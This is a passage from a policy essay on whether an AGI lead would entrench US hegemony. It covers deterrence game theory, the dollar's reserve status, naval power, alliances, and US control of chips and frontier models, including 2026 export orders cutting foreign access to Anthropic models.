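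If both sides could survive being second for a while, neither would have much reason to attack first. But this resilience conflicts with MAIM, which works only if each side's data centres stay vulnerable. If the United States protected its AI industry so well that China could no longer disrupt it, China might feel less secure and act before the protection was complete. Defending weapons, command systems and power grids would be less provocative than defending the data centres that train frontier models.

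In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, instead of threatening preventive war. Whether governments would keep such promises depends on what they would gain by breaking them. Root (2026) examines this with game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but sabotage is each country's better choice whatever the other does.

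Illustrative payoffs show how this works. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **The United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and nothing by cooperating. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and each gets 2, instead of the 3 each would get if both cooperated.

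Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because the threat of being punished later for cheating usually gives players a reason to cooperate. One reason this might fail with AGI is that a winner with a decisive weapon would no longer fear punishment.

Cooperation becomes possible once Root includes risks that build up and hurt both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI or loss of control over it. Suppose that each country that chooses sabotage adds a risk *r* of a disaster that costs both countries 10 points. There are then three ranges:

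- If *r* is below 10 percent, both countries still choose sabotage.
- If *r* is between 10 and 20 percent, each country cooperates if it expects the other to, and sabotages if it doesn't. Both outcomes are equilibria, so trust and verification decide which one occurs.
- If *r* is above 20 percent, each country does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

These thresholds come from the chosen payoffs and would change with them. But they show why beliefs about AI safety matter to the military balance. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a country in such a race risks being overtaken, triggering a war or losing control of its own AI. Only the danger of losing control threatens both countries in the same way, whoever is ahead. A government has a selfish reason for restraint if it takes this danger seriously,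 but not if it dismisses the danger and thinks only about what it could win. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They do not think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, and they warn Washington against provoking it to start.

### Could anyone keep military dominance?

Balancing makes lasting military dominance over nuclear powers unlikely, provided rivals have a few years to respond. The leader would have to find and destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons. The rival only needs a few warheads to survive and the leader to be unsure where they are. Even with much weaker AI, it can achieve this with decoys, more launchers and new ways to deliver a bomb. A leader that found a way to overcome these defenses would also have to attack before the rival developed its next countermeasure.

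That conclusion would fail if AI produced decades of military progress in a year or two and the leader could build the new systems just as quickly. It might also fail if a breakthrough in intelligence gathering went unnoticed. Publicly released American models lead Chinese ones by two to eight months, which is too short for the large construction programmes that Pimpale describes. But it could be long enough for a breakthrough in hacking or data analysis, especially if companies' unreleased models are further ahead.

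Seeking dominance would be dangerous in either case. Rivals will respond to what they think the leader can do, and they may overestimate it. The United States could provoke an arms race or a preventive attack by pursuing a disarming capability, even if it never managed to build one. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the winner of the race to AGI won't rule the world if deterrence holds, and will be in danger along with everyone else if it fails.

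A hegemon does not need to disarm every rival, though. The United States led much of the world throughout the Cold War while the Soviet Union had the power to destroy the United States. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a state with far better drones, missiles and cyberweapons could dominate many of them even if it could not dominate Russia, China or North Korea. It could also gain an advantage over a nuclear rival in disputes that the rival did not consider vital. Fearon thinks AGI would probably favour defenders in land warfare, because attackers have to cross open ground under accurate fire, but he allows that the first state to use it well might seize or hold marginal territory.

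## Would the dollar, military reach and alliances still bring privileges?

The United States can borrow cheaply, keep bases overseas and lead in writing international rules largely because of its dealings with friendly and neutral countries. An American lead in AGI would change those dealings, and could strengthen one of these privileges while weakening another.

### Why so many governments hold dollars

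A Brazilian company that sells soybeans to China usually prices them in dollars, because its other customers, its suppliers and its bank use dollars too. This is a network effect, in which each user makes the currency more useful to the others. Brazil's central bank keeps dollars in reserve to supply local banks and importers when they run short. It holds many of them as US government bonds, called Treasuries, because it can sell these quickly in a crisis. Such purchases raise the price of Treasuries, which lowers the interest Washington pays.

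Prasad (2026), in *Features and Fragilities of the International Monetary System*, compares the dollar with its two main rivals:

| Measure | Dollar | Euro | Renminbi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official currency reserves, end of 2025 | 57% | 20% | 2% |
| International payments, early 2026 (excluding those within the euro area) | 59% | 14% | 3% |
| Trade finance, early 2026 | 82% | about 6% | about 6% |
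| Government debt on the market, 2025 | $33.1 trillion | $14.5 trillion | $13.4 trillion |

The dollar's share of reserves was 71 percent in 2000. It fell to 56.7 percent by the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). No single currency has gained the share the dollar lost. The euro's share is lower than it was in 2007, and central banks have spread much of the money among smaller currencies such as the Australian and Canadian dollars.

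Reserves are also a poor measure of how many dollars governments control. Brad Setser and Alex Etra point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) that Asian governments now build up foreign assets through state banks and pension funds rather than official reserves. Chinese banks report $3.3 trillion in foreign assets. The commercial banks keep about 70 percent of their offshore foreign currency in dollars, compared with 55 percent of China's official reserves in 2019, the last year for which China disclosed the figure. China's dependence on the dollar has fallen less than its reserves suggest.

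### What is the privilege worth?

The economists Arvind Krishnamurthy and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen estimated in 2012 that the safety and liquidity of Treasuries had lowered their yields by an average of 0.73 percentage points between 1926 and 2008. The same reduction on the $31.3 trillion of federal debt that the public now holds would save the government about $230 billion a year.

The saving is probably much smaller today. One way to measure it is to compare Treasuries with other rich governments' bonds. Suppose a five-year German bond yields 2.5 percent and a contract that converts its euro payments into dollars adds 1.5 points, for a total of 4 percent in dollars. Investors who instead buy Treasuries yielding 3.8 percent give up 0.2 points for the convenience of holding them. NBER's *Convenience Yields* reports that this premium on five-year Treasuries turned negative in 2012 and has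 averaged −0.26 points since 2021, so by this measure Washington now pays slightly more to borrow than its peers.

Investors still accept lower returns to hold other safe dollar assets, so the premium on the dollar has lasted even though the premium on US government debt has not. More of the benefit now goes to banks and companies, including foreign ones, that can issue safe dollar bonds.

Du, Keerati and Schreger (2026), in *Decoupling Dollar and Treasury Privilege*, argue that a key reason is supply, since the United States has issued so many bonds relative to other rich countries. NBER's *The Decline of the US Treasury Premium* estimates that a 5-percentage-point rise in the debt-to-GDP ratio cuts the premium on long-term Treasuries by 0.94 points. That rate can't hold over large increases, because the rise in federal debt held by the public from about 35 percent of GDP in 2007 to about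 100 percent would then imply a fall of some 12 points. But the direction is plausible, and it means a government can use up its privilege by borrowing.

### Would an AI boom support the dollar?

The current AI boom has drawn a great deal of foreign money into American shares. *The Dollar's Hidden Dependence on the AI Trade* (Slok, 2026) reports record net foreign purchases, largely by investors who can't get the same exposure to AI at home. Foreigners remain wary of Donald Trump but have bought dollars to invest in technology companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

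Foreign investment in American AI shares supports the dollar's exchange rate, but it isn't the same as the privilege of issuing the world's reserve currency. A central bank holds Treasuries for emergencies, while a pension fund holds Nvidia shares for the return and may sell if the return disappoints. Most foreign shareholders also don't protect themselves against a fall in the dollar, so they would lose twice if AI shares and the dollar fell together. This is a realistic danger, because American shares, bonds and the dollar all fell after Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025. In the 2008 crisis, by contrast, investors rushed into dollars even though the crisis had started in the United States.

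AI itself could be a more lasting source of demand for dollars. *The Monetary Order in the Age of AI* (Agarwala, 2026) describes a "compute-dollar", by analogy with the petrodollars of the 1970s, when oil exporters sold oil for dollars and invested much of the money in the United States. An article in Project Syndicate (2026) also describes an emerging system in which the world buys a critical input in dollars and the money flows back into dollar assets.

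The analogy with oil is inexact, because American companies sell most of the AI services, whereas foreigners sold the oil. The closest equivalents to the oil exporters are the countries that supply the hardware. The combined current account surpluses of Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rose by $94 billion in 2025, according to *External Sector Report* (Allen, Caruso Bloeck and colleagues, 2026), partly because American companies imported so much equipment for AI. Insurers and pension funds in these countries put much of their foreign savings into dollar assets. Chinese open-weight models reduce buyers' need for dollars, since a Brazilian company can run one in a local data centre and pay in reais.

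### Could AI push holders out?

Faster growth from AGI would do less to ease Washington's debt problem if interest rates rose too. The ratio of debt to GDP changes each year by roughly (*r* − *g*)*d* + *p*, where *r* is the interest rate, *g* is growth, *d* is the existing ratio and *p* is the deficit before interest. With debt at 100 percent of GDP, interest and growth both at 4 percent and *p* at 3 percent of GDP, the ratio rises by 3 points a year. If AI adds 2 points to growth, the ratio rises by only 1 point a year, but if interest rates also go up by 2 points, it rises by 3 points again.

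Interest rates might well rise, because companies would borrow heavily to build data centres and people who expected to be richer would save less. Allen and colleagues find that interest rates worldwide, after inflation, have risen steadily since 2023, and that American budget deficits and technology investment are a major reason. Washington refinances its debt over several years, so faster growth would help sooner than higher rates would hurt. The gain from growth could still disappear if AI moved income from wages to profits, which the United States taxes more lightly, or if the government had to support millions of people who lost their jobs. The BIS's *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (2026) also warns about record public debt combined with heavily indebted hedge funds, which may have to sell their bonds in a panic.

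Sanctions give some holders a political reason to move out of the dollar. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, which showed other governments that theirs could be frozen too if they quarreled with Washington. In a 2026 survey by OMFIF, a London think tank, more central banks planned to cut their dollar holdings over the next decade than to add to them. Al-Bilad's *استطلاع* (2026) reports that this had never happened before. Only 5 percent of reserve managers were considering buying more dollars, compared with 32 percent for gold, according to La Tribune's *Les banques centrales accélèrent leur diversification du dollar vers l’or et l’euro* (2026).

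So far, these are mostly intentions. Prasad calculates that the value of central banks' gold more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, but that rising prices explain 96 percent of the increase. The weight of gold they held grew by only about 3.5 percent. AI could turn more of the intentions into sales of dollar assets by making sanctions more effective. Software that examined every payment would catch evasion that human investigators miss, and the better sanctions worked, the more a likely target would gain by leaving the dollar before they were imposed.

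Leaving the dollar is expensive, though. Foreigners own $71 trillion of American assets, and Americans own $43 trillion of foreign ones. American debts are almost all in dollars, while in 2007 about 70 percent of American foreign assets were in other currencies. If that share still holds, a 10 percent fall in the dollar would raise the dollar value of America's foreign assets by about $3 trillion, and foreigners would bear the corresponding loss. Prasad calls this the "dollar trap".

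Correa, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) attribute the dollar's position to the size and strength of the American economy, the depth of its financial markets and confidence in its institutions. AGI could enlarge the economy and the markets, but it would not make American courts or the Federal Reserve more independent. A Chinese lead in AI would not make the renminbi a replacement either. Fortune (2026) notes that the issuer of the main reserve currency must let money move in and out freely, and Beijing still restricts this. China is also one of the world's largest buyers of reserves, and holds about $3.1 trillion more than the rest of the world holds in renminbi.

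### Command of the commons

Barry Posen's *Command of the Commons* (2003) defines the commons as the sea, space and the air above about 15,000 feet. Other states use these areas, but the United States gets far more military use out of them, can credibly threaten to keep others out, and would defeat any state that tried to keep it out. Posen contrasted the commons with the "contested zone" of coasts, cities and low altitudes, where a weaker enemy has a good chance of doing serious damage. American law requires the navy to keep at least 11 aircraft carriers, while China has three.

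Cheap weapons have already made the contested zone harder to control. From late 2023 the Houthis, who rule part of Yemen, attacked merchant ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles. American warships shot down nearly everything aimed at them but could not keep the route open, and most large container lines sent their ships round Africa for more than a year.

AI could extend the contested zone far out to sea. A propeller drone like Iran's Shahed flies at about 185 kilometres an hour, so it takes about eight hours to cover 1,500 kilometres. A carrier can move more than 400 kilometres in that time, which makes a drone that can only fly to fixed coordinates useless against it. A drone that can recognise a ship, or receive new positions from AI that scans satellite images, could still find it.

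An attacker then gains an advantage by sending more drones than the defender has interceptors. Suppose a carrier's escorts have 300 interceptors, each with a 90 percent chance of stopping a drone. If the enemy sends 300 drones, about 30 get through. If it sends 400, about 130 do, because the escorts have no interceptors left for the last hundred. At $50,000 each, those hundred extra drones cost $5 million, while the newest American carrier cost about $13 billion. Guns, jamming and lasers would stop some of the drones, and a small warhead is unlikely to sink a ship that size. But one could destroy the aircraft on deck, and a carrier isn't much use without them.

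The same technology can also help the stronger side. A leader in AGI could replace some carriers with large numbers of robot submarines and long-range drones, track every ship on the ocean and threaten all of them. This might give it greater command of the open sea than Posen described. Building such a fleet requires mass production, and Chinese yards build more than half of the world's merchant shipping, while American yards build about 0.1 percent. If China could turn that capacity to military robots faster than the United States could build its own, the American navy might lose command of the western Pacific even if American AI models were better.

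American military reach also depends on foreign bases, which need the host government's permission. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, and the army had to change its plan weeks before the war. Bases near an enemy would become more vulnerable to drones, so governments would take a greater risk by hosting them. But AI could reduce the need for bases, and so for other governments' permission, if robots could stay at sea for months.

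### When does protection become subordination?

An ally would have a lot to gain from American AGI, which might bring it better missile defence, more secure computer networks and early access to whatever the AI invented. But it would also have a new reason to worry that the United States would need it less. The United States values allies for their bases, soldiers, suppliers, markets and political support, and AGI could provide substitutes for several of these.

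To illustrate the effect on bargaining, suppose an ally values American protection at 10 and going it alone at 4. It would accept concessions, on trade or technology for example, that it values at up to 6 in total. AGI might raise the value of protection to 12 and lower the value of going it alone to 1, because an unprotected country would be in more danger, possibly from the United States itself. The ally would then accept concessions worth up to 11. It would be more loyal, but the worst deal it would accept would leave it with 1 instead of 4.

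A protected ally has become a subordinate when it stays mainly because leaving is too dangerous. This happened to the allies of Athens. In 478 BC Greek cities formed a league under Athenian leadership to fight Persia, with a common treasury on the island of Delos. When Naxos tried to leave, the Athenians besieged it and forced it back in. By 454 BC they had moved the treasury to Athens. Most of the allies had stopped supplying ships and paid money instead, so they were financing the fleet that kept them in the league. After Athens lost an army and much of its fleet in Sicily in 413 BC, many of the allies revolted.

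A country that relied on American AI for its defence would be in much the same position as the cities that gave up their ships. Its best protection would be to keep some military power of its own and something the leader needs. European governments are already building up their own military power. The Ideas Letter reports that their core defence spending has doubled since 2019, that Germany intends to double its budget by 2029, and that France plans to enlarge its nuclear arsenal and temporarily station some of the weapons in allied countries.

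Washington has encouraged this. Its National Security Strategy of November 2025 calls on allies to take "primary responsibility for their regions". That saves the United States money, but it also makes acting without the United States a better option for allies, so they will concede less to keep its support. A government that expected AGI to replace its allies might not mind. But if AGI came late, or spread quickly to other countries, the United States would have given up leverage over its allies without gaining an advantage to replace it.

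### Rules from a state that needs nobody's consent

The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes in the IMF, and the biggest decisions there need 85 percent, so it can block them on its own. But a veto can't make other countries adopt American rules. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, when the United States had no rival, and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change came into force in 2005 although the United States had refused to ratify it.

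Trade gives the clearest example of a lost chance to write the rules. The Obama administration led negotiations for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, an agreement among 12 countries. Trump withdrew in 2017, when the United States was no weaker than it had been the year before. The other 11 countries went ahead without it and suspended 22 provisions, most of which American negotiators had wanted.

*The Weaponized World Economy*, a *Foreign Affairs* article by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how the United States has used its economic position against other countries. AGI might seem to make those countries' consent unnecessary. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a 2025 essay on the same subject, Farrell suggests that the Biden administration's China policy rested on a bet that if the United States was first to build self-improving AI, any leverage it had lost along the way would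 be trivial. Farrell doubts the bet and thinks that other countries, tired of American threats, may come to prefer Chinese technology.

Even if the bet succeeded, unwilling followers would be hard to govern. Suppose 190 states each have to keep 100 rules, for a total of 19,000 cases. The hegemon would have 950 cases to deal with if states complied willingly in 95 percent of them, and 9,500 if they complied willingly in half. AI could detect violations easily, but the hegemon would still have to punish them, and punishment usually harms the punisher too. A state with overwhelming strength could accept that harm in the cases it cared about most. It would have more trouble securing the routine cooperation that most international rules require, such as honest reporting on an epidemic or a bank failure.

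Other states might still accept the kind of bargain Ikenberry describes, if they believed the offer. But a leader has a motive to make that bargain because its lead is temporary. A state that expected its lead to last forever would lack that motive, and other states would know this, so they would have reason to doubt its offer. The offer could be more credible if the state accepted limits before it built AGI, while it still needed something from the others in return.

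### Does order need a leader that others accept?

The 2008 financial crisis is good evidence for the hegemonic stability view that order needs a leader. Banks around the world ran short of dollars, so the Federal Reserve lent dollars to other central banks, with loans peaking at about $580 billion that December. Prasad argues that this prevented a worse disaster because everyone wanted dollars and one trusted central bank could supply them without limit. If there had been several leading currencies, each with its own weaknesses, frightened investors might have rushed from one to another. An AI boom that ended in a crash would create the same need for emergency lending.

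But the United States could supply this help in 2008 because other governments trusted the Federal Reserve to provide it. Prasad now worries that a president who judges everything by short-term American interests might prevent the Fed from lending as freely. A leading country that was far richer but less interested in the rest of the world would not provide much stability.

The objection from legitimacy goes further. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, writing in prison in the 1930s, described hegemony as a balance of coercion and consent. On that view, a state that rules by coercion alone is dominant but not hegemonic. Chase-Dunn and Zhai explain how a hierarchy loses consent through what they call "inequality overshoot". Some inequality can benefit even those at the bottom, because a leader brings order, but as most hierarchies age they become more unequal than this benefit justifies,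 and resistance grows. Past hegemons took generations to reach that point, but one whose economy doubled every year or two while others stood still could reach it within a decade.

Sharing the gains could delay this. If an American AGI produced cheap medicines and energy for everyone, many people might accept a very unequal order, as many accepted American leadership after 1945 while it made them richer. But they would accept it only while the benefits continued, and the leader could end those benefits at any time.

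### Which privileges would survive a refusal to cooperate?

A simple test is to imagine that other governments stopped cooperating and ask what the United States would have left.

| Privilege | If others refused to cooperate | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap borrowing | Most of it would go, though those who left would lose money too | Consent, reinforced by the cost of leaving |
| Control of the open sea, high air and space | It would survive | Strength |
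| Overseas bases | The United States would lose them or have to hold them by force | Consent |
| Allied support | Frightened allies might obey, but few would volunteer | Consent, and fear of other states |
| Blocking international rules | It would survive | Strength |
| Getting others to adopt rules | Only rules worth enforcing by threat would survive | Consent |

An American lead in AGI would probably reinforce the two privileges that depend on strength, if American industry could build enough weapons. It would not protect the other privileges, and the United States could destroy them by how it used its lead. If China led instead, it could challenge American control of the seas near China quite soon, but it would have to build the other privileges almost from nothing. It has one treaty ally, North Korea, and its currency makes up 2 percent of the world's reserves.

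Privileges that depend on others' consent can shrink even as America's lead grows, and to some extent this has already happened. Since 2021 the American economy has pulled further ahead of China's at market exchange rates, and American companies have led the AI boom. Over the same years the premium on five-year Treasuries fell further below zero, and central banks that plan to sell dollars came to outnumber those that plan to buy them. Heavy borrowing explains part of the fall in the premium, so the fall doesn't only reflect how others view American leadership. A government that tracked only GDP, computing power and military spending would have missed both changes.

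## Could control of chips and models become a new source of hegemonic power?

Control of chokepoints is the privilege that AI could enlarge most directly, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips and run the best models. The usual account of how a state benefits from such a position is "weaponized interdependence", which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out in 2019. Network effects like the dollar's tend to concentrate global networks in a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

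After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained records from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment instructions between banks, to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

Many important products give no such power. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) gives three tests of a true chokepoint. One country or group of close allies must have a near monopoly, buyers must be unable to find a substitute quickly, and a cutoff must hurt the target far more than the state that imposes it. The American consumer market fails the first test, because the United States buys only about 13 percent of the world's imports. When Trump raised tariffs in 2025, Brazil and China sold less to Americans but still exported record amounts overall. Medical masks failed the second test. China supplied about three quarters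 of American masks in early 2020, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year.

### The four layers of AI

A company that uses a frontier model depends on the model, the data centre that runs it, the chips in that data centre and the machines that make the chips. The United States has much more power over some of these layers than others.

American control is least direct over chipmaking machines. ASML's machines contain American parts, and under American pressure the Dutch government has kept the company from selling its most advanced ones to China since 2019. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports on Senate proposals to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. These proposals suggest that the two governments have not gone as far as Washington wants.

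Washington has more control over chips. Fishman puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market above 85 percent. Its share of all AI computing power is lower because Google and others design chips for their own use. TSMC depends on American equipment, and in 2020 the United States used that dependence to stop TSMC from making Huawei-designed chips without a licence. After a sale, though, American officials can't easily see where a chip goes or how it is used.

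Cloud companies can see more of how their chips are used, because they rent out computing power and keep the chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle together have more than 70 percent of the world market. A November 2026 rule also gives Washington information about foreign data centres. Those that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify their end users. They also need a licence to use advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing power to such customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

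A company that provides a model over the internet has both powers in their most complete form, because it receives every request and can refuse any of them. Anthropic, for example, keeps customers' data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to detect misuse, and a 2018 law lets American courts order American companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Winter-Levy and Leicht add that a country can't stockpile a model's answers against a cutoff, as it can oil or weapons.

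### Selling everything or holding it back

American policy has moved back and forth between spreading this technology and rationing it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip sales to most countries, exempting 18 close allies and partners. The Trump administration dropped it in May. In July Trump ordered the government to promote exports of complete AI packages of chips, servers, data systems, models, security measures and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages, and the government can support them with loans and diplomacy.

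Officials hoped that foreigners who built on American products would find it hard to switch. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, spoke of getting even China "addicted" to American chips. Others in the administration wanted to restrict sales to slow China down. Fishman points out that the right choice depends on the goal. If Washington wants to deter an invasion of Taiwan, it should let China become dependent on American chips and keep a cutoff as a threat. If it wants a weaker Chinese military, it should cut China off now. A mix of the two policies gives China the technology while also encouraging it to develop substitutes.

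The November 2026 rule moved policy back towards rationing. Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington considers likely routes for smuggling. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore wait for permission while an American competitor builds a data centre nearby, which would give American companies control of more of the region's computing power.

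Farrell and Newman also stress that a state needs competent institutions to exploit a hub. In a passage quoted in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, they accuse the Trump administration of gutting its own capacity to analyse information. The origin of the November rule suggests some disarray. The Commerce Department's export-control office normally writes such rules, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote this one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

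### Who lost access to models in 2026?

Until 2026 almost anyone who could pay could use the best American models. That changed in April, when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. It wanted defenders to use the model to fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic chose 12 American technology companies as an inner circle and admitted about 40 other organisations, The Decoder reports. The British government was already testing the model, but authorities elsewhere in Europe could learn almost nothing about it.

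Politico contacted eight cybersecurity agencies in continental Europe, and Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic’s Spooky AI Party* describes their envy of the American and British governments. Banks in the European Union still had no access in May, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). They were promised only that Anthropic would brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors threats to the financial system. The Paypers reports that Anthropic did promise to extend the programme to British financial institutions.

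Anthropic chose the first restriction itself, but the American government soon intervened. *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (Leicht) reports that the government objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power, when Anthropic proposed to give more users access. Meanwhile, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American agencies, including the National Security Agency, were testing the model for defence and espionage. The Next Web attributes the European reaction more to this unequal access than to the model itself. Allies had reason to worry, because American agencies might be able to find holes in European networks that the Europeans could not yet find themselves.

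A much blunter cutoff followed on June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that an export-control order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. To comply, the company shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic understood that the order was prompted by a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards, but argued that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government lifted the order by June 30, and RANE (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to restore Fable the next day.

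The order would have been a poor attempt at coercion. It failed Fishman's third test because Americans lost access along with foreigners, and an American company lost sales. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, calls European fears overblown for much the same reason. He sees the order as a hasty response to a security scare, and thinks a government intent on bullying its allies would choose a less self-destructive method.

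That is probably right about the motive, but the order still showed that Washington could cut off foreign users in an evening. The order also did damage at home, partly because Anthropic could not quickly separate foreigners from Americans. If companies learn to check their users' nationality, a later order could spare Americans. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again, even as Anthropic prepares to give Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

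European officials responded by asking for promises. Roberto Viola, the European Union's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington in the summer to sign the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for AI supply chains. Reiners reports that Viola's main request was a guarantee of access to American chips and models, and that he went home without one. The EU and Canada have since begun looking for alternatives together.

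### Rare earths and the limits of American pressure

China has shown that a state can win concessions from the United States with a chokepoint of its own, in this case rare earths. These are 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in cars, missiles and robots. China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began to require licences to export seven of them. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May. Washington banned sales of chip-design software to China that same month, then lifted the ban in July as part of a truce.

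The second round began in September, when the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted Chinese companies to any firm in which they owned at least a 50 percent stake. On October 9 Beijing announced far wider mineral controls, which would have covered some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, then made a deal with Xi Jinping three weeks later.

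The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists what each side gave up. Washington cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and suspended for a year both the new ownership rule and a set of measures against Chinese shipping. China suspended the October controls, agreed to buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year through 2028, and promised to stop shipments of certain chemicals used to make fentanyl. The White House also claimed that new Chinese licences would in effect remove the mineral controls imposed since 2023, but the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted press reports that suggested otherwise.

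The ownership rule was the most telling concession because Washington had presented it as a matter of national security, whereas the tariffs were partly a bargaining tool from the start. Neither government has made the truce permanent, and the short extensions let each keep threatening to restore its controls. The Chinese pause now runs until January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives the same end date for the American one. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that China's separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States stays suspended until January 27.

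The threat of losing Chinese rare earths may restrain Washington even when Beijing does nothing. In November 2026 Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. But Washington issued its rule on remote access to chips the same day. Rare earths have given China some influence over how hard the United States presses its chip restrictions, though Washington still bans sales of its most advanced chips to China.

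Fishman explains their power by comparing the costs to each side. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30 percent of the American supply of just one of these metals, neodymium, would cut American GDP by 2.2 percent, or more than $600 billion. That seems high, but even if the true figure were a tenth as large, the United States would lose about $60 billion, far more than China would lose in sales.

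### What could allies withhold?

The American AI industry also depends on allies and partners for ASML's machines, TSMC's chips and South Korean high-bandwidth memory. Winter-Levy and Leicht think ASML's position is especially strong because chipmakers continuously need its machines and expertise. A country that sells a store of training data, by contrast, may have nothing left to bargain with once the buyer has copied it.

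European governments have already used this position in a small way. France held up the EU's entry into Pax Silica until it received informal assurances that Europe would not have to copy American export controls on products such as ASML's machines. The assurances preserved some European control over exports but did not give Europe any control over what it imports.

A Dutch cutoff would be a much weaker threat than a Chinese one. If ASML stopped serving American customers, existing American data centres would keep running, and the shortage would take years to build up. Washington could immediately withhold military protection or parts for ASML's machines. Taiwan is even less likely to threaten the country it counts on for help against China. Allied suppliers can therefore resist demands more easily than they can make them. In *Why the United States Needs Europe*, Bosticco (2026) argues that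 Washington should give these suppliers a stake in building the technology instead of exploiting their dependence.

### What can other countries do?

Middle powers such as France, India and Britain have capable governments and large economies, but they lack the money, energy and computing power to build frontier models on their own. Winter-Levy and Leicht think these countries risk "technological vassalage". AI will bring them cybercrime and job losses whether or not they have the best models, and their access to those models depends on decisions in Washington and Beijing. They can align with the United States or China, play one off against the other, or try to build their own AI. Events in 2026 were a rough test of each strategy.

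Britain has aligned itself with the United States, and in return it could test Mythos before its neighbours. But British users lost Fable in June like everyone else. Winter-Levy and Leicht also cite reports that Washington suspended a technology deal with Britain in December 2025 over a dispute about food standards. Malaysia courted investment from both sides, and its companies now need licences for American chips. France has its own model developer, Mistral, which no American order can shut down, but Mistral's models are well behind the frontier.

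Leicht describes how an attempt at self-sufficiency could go wrong. A government protects its own AI developers by keeping out better foreign models. Companies that have to use the inferior domestic models then struggle against foreign competitors, so the government protects them too. South Korea and Taiwan once sheltered their industries and later returned to world markets, but they were growing faster than their competitors, whereas a country that sheltered itself from an AI boom would be growing more slowly. If it grew at 2 percent a year while the AI leaders grew at 5, it would be 64 percent richer after 25 years, but its economy would be only half as large relative to theirs as it was at the start. Leicht calls this the "permanent periphery", where life might be comfortable but people would have little say in world affairs.

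Researchers at RAND also argue that AI will frustrate strategic autonomy, the ability to act without depending on a great power. Even a domestic data centre gives a country limited protection against such dependence because, as Winter-Levy and Leicht note, a foreign model running there soon falls behind without updates, and the centre's chips need replacing.

Leicht proposes that middle powers offer American companies sites, electricity and political support for data centres in exchange for guaranteed access. Washington would have reason not to break such a deal, because doing so would put at risk computing power that American companies had already paid for. *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026) objects to the idea that Europe should pay almost any price for the latest models. The June order also shows that hosting a data centre does not guarantee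 access. It applied to people by nationality, so French users would have lost Fable even if the model had been running in France. To enforce the deal, a host country would need to be willing to cut off the electricity in return and accept the resulting dispute.

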